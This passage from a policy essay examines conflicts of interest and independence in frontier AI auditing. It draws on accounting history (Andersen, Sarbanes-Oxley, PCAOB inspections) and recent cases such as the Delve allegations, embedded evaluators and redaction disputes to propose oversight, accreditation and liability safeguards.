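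After Enron collapsed, it emerged that Andersen employees had destroyed documents about the audit. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff. The cost of exposure, *L*, was almost the firm's entire business, but it didn't deter the people who made the decisions.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stops auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and makes the lead partner rotate off after five years. It also puts an independent committee of the company's board in charge of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported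 making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

The large accounting firms face similar conflicts in AI. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's business software, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to its 470,000 employees. Buying a client's product on ordinary terms is a fairly minor tie, since most firms will soon use some developer's models. Reselling it is more serious because the auditor earns more when the product sells well, and an adverse safety report could hurt sales.

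The consultancy Accenture has a larger commercial stake in Anthropic, which it now evaluates. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. At $500,000 a year per specialist, $1 billion would pay for 400 people for five years. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the whole field of frontier safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people full-time. The investment could do more to relieve the shortage of evaluators than any other commitment so far. But Accenture's other business with Anthropic would disqualify it under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding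 independent evaluation.

### Small evaluators that depend on one client

Unlike Andersen, a small firm can depend on a single client for most of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Even a firm that audited every customer in the market, the six signatories of the accord, for equal fees and did no other work would get 16.7% of its income from each, which is above the 15% threshold.

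A firm with a single $1 million frontier audit would need at least $5.7 million of other income to keep that audit within 15% of its total income. It could earn that from ordinary businesses, though the work would take up some of its specialists' time. Brundage and colleagues think frontier auditing may need a higher threshold. A higher threshold is a reasonable concession at first, if firms publish the percentage.

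Share ownership is harder to deal with because so many experts have worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it. They add that former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. An expert might therefore be unable to lead an audit for years, even after deciding to leave the industry for good.

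### Low-cost certifiers and the allegations against Delve

Sellers of cheap certificates have a reason to be lenient with every client, even though they don't depend on any one of them. A reputation for easy passes attracts customers who only want a document to show to their own buyers.

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security certificates. In *Delve* (March 2026), an anonymous writer called DeepDelver alleged that the company faked evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and sent clients to firms that approved the reports without proper checks. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that the accusations drew on hundreds of leaked draft reports, and that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of several certificates. Captain Compliance also sells compliance services, so it gains when customers distrust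 a cheaper rival.

Delve disputes the allegations. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports the company's explanation that the reports resembled one another because they used standard industry templates. It also names three clients that said they were moving to other platforms. Templates could plausibly explain much of the similar wording, since SOC 2 reports follow a set structure. They would not explain test results written before anybody did the tests, if that part of the accusation is true.

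IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that bought and relied on a flawed certificate may be legally liable for it. They therefore have a reason to check certificates themselves, and they can start with the price. In Gujarat, the price of an audit was too low to pay for the measurements. At $12,500 per person-week, a $50,000 audit of a frontier developer would pay for four person-weeks of specialist work, but even a basic audit needs about 24. A low price doesn't prove fraud, since software can do some of the work, but the seller should be able to explain it.

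A standard-setter that also certifies and insures products, as AIUC does, could face similar pressure to keep its certificate easy to get.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this and called on governments to require it of other companies. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". By November Amodei wanted legislation,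 and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for it, including one on testing and auditing and another on embedded evaluators.

Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a badge and a desk at a company would go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, become their friends and find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards also worried about cultural capture. But Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, which is hard to get without spending time in the building. One solution would be for an embedded team to collect records and conduct interviews, while colleagues who never work at the developer decide what to conclude. The embedded staff could also move to another client after a year or two.

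Amodei's precedent is the government supervisors who sometimes work inside large banks, and their record is mixed. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. He found that they had been too deferential to the banks. Those supervisors had legal powers, and the banks couldn't send them away. Evaluators invited in by a developer are in a weaker position, as Gyges also argues when comparing METR with a bank regulator.

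The other main objection is to redaction. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators may publish their findings, but Anthropic can remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

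METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was an early test of this. Anthropic said it made redactions to keep secrets from competitors, which is plausible for an account of how a company speeds up its research. But METR explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not judge whether METR had chosen the right one. The episode supports Edwards's prediction that commercial interests would shape redactions, though it does not show that Anthropic hid anything unfavourable. METR had also secured the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material. Without that right, readers might not have known how much was missing.

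To limit the damage, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The arbitrator would need to understand the secrets well enough to judge which would help a competitor, so it would have to hire from the same small pool of people as the auditors.

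### What the US accounting board has achieved

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. A government would have final approval of its standards, but the overseer could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. To keep any one interest from controlling it, they would give it several sources of funding, let more than one government appoint board members, and include many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

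The PCAOB inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A high share of the audits it inspects fail, even at the Big Four.

| Inspection year | Audits with too little evidence, all firms | Audits with too little evidence, Big Four in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so these rates are not estimates for all audits. A failure also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, after more than twenty years of inspections, the best-resourced audit firms lacked enough evidence in a fifth of the audits inspected. AI auditors have newer methods and fewer agreed criteria, so they will probably do worse at first.

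There is better evidence that inspections help. Some countries used to keep the board's inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The possibility of a check seems to have made auditors more candid, as it did in Gujarat.

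An overseer can have problems with independence too. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The US securities regulator fined it $50 million for this in 2019. Such leaks would be harder to prevent in frontier AI, where inspectors and auditors would often be former colleagues. An overseer can also face political pressure. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the securities regulator, though the Senate dropped the plan.

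An AI overseer would have far fewer audits to inspect, so it could inspect all of them. Three inspectors, each with 40 weeks a year available for inspections, could spend 20 person-weeks on each of six frontier audits, a quarter of the time an AAL-2 audit takes. At $500,000 per inspector, this would cost $1.5 million a year. Six audits would be too few to show much about trends, because one bad audit would mean a failure rate of 17%, but other firms could still learn a lot from detailed criticism of a single audit.

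Until a government creates such a body, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on audit quality, published at least every three months. They propose measuring, among other things, whether two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If agreement is low, buyers would know that an audit's result depends heavily on whom they hire.

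### Accreditation in tiers

The accreditation programme Brundage and colleagues propose would start with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could add endorsements in specialties such as information security, biosecurity or alignment (the study of whether models pursue the goals their developers intend). An organisation with enough certified staff and a good system for checking its own work could earn accreditation, which governments could require for some contracts. California's registry could list each auditor's endorsements, and Virginia could require endorsements for the licences it is studying.

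Gujarat's auditors had to hold degrees and renew their certificates, but 29% of their readings were still false passes. Auditors can also cheat on exams. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of its staff had shared answers to training tests. Renewal of an AI auditor's accreditation should therefore depend partly on inspections of its real audits, not on exams alone.

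The first examiners would be hard to choose because most people who could judge a test for dangerous capabilities have worked for a developer or an evaluator. An evaluator that helps write the exam could make it easy for its own staff and hard for new competitors. A programme could reduce this risk by publishing each firm's pass rate and giving seats on its board to experts from fields such as aviation safety.

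### Lawsuits and safe harbours

A developer might sue an auditor over a harsh report that reduced the developer's share price, and fear of such a lawsuit makes the auditor less willing to publish bad news. People harmed by a model might also sue over a lenient report that missed the danger, and fear of that makes the auditor more careful. In the earlier formula, a developer's threat to sue raises *F*, what the auditor loses by being honest, and a victim's right to sue raises *L*, what the auditor loses if it is exposed.

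Auditors should therefore have stronger legal protection against claims by developers than against claims by victims. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect auditors from legal claims if they followed disclosed rules for testing, reported faults responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions.

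Unlimited liability to victims could still drive good auditors away. Germany addresses a similar problem by capping the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence, with no cap for gross negligence. A similar cap for AI auditors would make the risk easier to insure while leaving careless firms exposed to large losses.

The safe harbours would also cover outside researchers who test a developer's products without an invitation. Developers sometimes suspend the accounts of people who try to make a model misbehave, because such tests can look like misuse. Brundage and colleagues point out that even without a law, developers could promise not to suspend or sue good-faith testers, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws. These researchers might find problems that an auditor missed or kept quiet about.

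Some lawmakers may want to protect audited developers from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit by an unqualified firm would make almost everyone else worse off. It would also greatly increase demand for lenient auditors, because a favourable report would protect the developer in court as well as reassure its customers.
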